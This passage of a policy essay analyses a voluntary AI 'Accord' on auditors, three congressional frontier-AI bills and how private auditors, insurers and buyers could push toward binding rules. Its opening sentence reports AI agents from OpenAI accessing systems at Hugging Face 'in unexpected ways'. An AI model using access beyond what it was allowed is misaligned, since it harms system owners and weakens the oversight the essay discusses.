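The controls deal with a real danger. The White House says they should ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

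The promises about auditors are much looser. Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so they may be able to keep this promise without changing much. It is not illegal for a company to miss a deadline.

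### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major frontier AI proposals by early December, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in how much they would leave to private bodies.

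| Proposal | Main sponsors and status | What it adds | Private role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan. She published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November. | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations evaluate developers |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff. He announced it on 3 December. | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations do the testing behind the approval |
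| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It is a discussion draft. | Compulsory safety standards, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies do the testing |

Insurers would probably fill the private role in the SAFE AI Act. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give insurers more reason to inspect the developers. Private verifiers would have less to do under the bill, although the government might hire some of their staff.

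Even this bill would leave a long gap, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once.

### The case that the Accord replaces a law

The Accord came when some legislators were considering much stronger rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, the companies and the president had agreed to the Accord, which did neither. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, so the Accord gave him a way to respond to public concern without regulating.

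It also nearly meets the condition that Malhotra and colleagues identified. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which dominate the business market for AI models, have all signed. Amazon and Microsoft have not, but a voter who hears that the other three agreed to audits could easily think the whole industry has joined. The words "auditor" and "board committee" suggest the kind of supervision that banks face, even though nobody can punish a company for failing an audit.

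Secrecy makes it harder for legislators to know whether they still need to act. A separate voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was still confidential in September. AI policy groups asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The case that the Accord prepares one

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force. Even if it does not, demand for auditors could help prepare for FRONTIER and MONITOR, which both depend on private verifiers. There are currently very few verifiers, and six large companies looking for auditors at once should persuade more people to enter the field and show which audit contracts work. This demand should also create a constituency for verification laws. Fathom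 (2026), which has promoted state laws on independent verification organisations, welcomed the original FRONTIER Act within hours of its announcement.

Legislators have already borrowed from private practice. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and that a law should require them everywhere. The SAFE AI Act would also put evaluators inside companies, but they would work for the government.

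Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, followed a similar path from private practice to law. Leading developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists them among the main subjects of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed. This is good evidence that private measures can shape a law, but they can also limit what it requires. California's SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to do what the leading ones already did, and lets them weaken a framework if they publish the change and their reasons.

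Congress's proposals have become stronger since the companies signed the Accord. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. The September draft in the Senate would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and two of them go further than any earlier proposal. A poll that Hashim and colleagues mention found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, so the Accord does not seem to have satisfied the public.

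This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the claim that the Accord has already weakened legislation. The new proposals may be a response to the year's security incidents, and they might have been even stronger without the Accord. Proposing a bill is also much easier than passing one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, at least for now, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer.

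The next few months will be a better test. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The companies are due to have their minimum standards in place four weeks later. The Accord will have helped prepare a law if legislators write those standards into a bill, and will have delayed one if former supporters of a bill say that Congress should first wait to see how the Accord works.

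### What a private actor can do about it

Private actors can design their measures so that legislators find them easy to copy and hard to use as an excuse.

An auditor, insurer or group of buyers can set a date, such as 31 December 2028, when the terms of its scheme become stricter, so that nobody mistakes the scheme for a permanent settlement. A developer could agree, for example, that if no federal law requires audits by then, its auditor may publish everything except security secrets. This would be better than letting the scheme expire, because Congress may still have done nothing by that date and the public would lose the only check it had.

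Public reporting helps legislators see where voluntary action has failed. An auditor could refuse work under the Accord unless it is allowed to publish its conclusions, the requests the company turned down and the problems the company left unfixed. Buyers and insurers could publish totals of the incidents reported to them without naming customers. A regulator would also need this information to write a sensible rule.

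A private scheme should not protect its members from lawsuits. If legislation is delayed, victims can still sue, and a lawsuit can expose evidence that a voluntary scheme would leave hidden. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, many of which showed what their research body and youth programmes were for.

Finally, private actors can openly support binding rules, and they should say which ones. In 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on policies it had advocated since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026),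 in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules later. He has a good point about the word "imminent", because evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened is usually ambiguous, and a company could dispute that evidence until after it released the model.

Investors and corporate buyers can ask a developer what position it takes on each bill, what amendments it has requested, and what its trade associations are telling legislators. A developer that praises regulation in public but lobbies against every bill would find those questions hard to answer.
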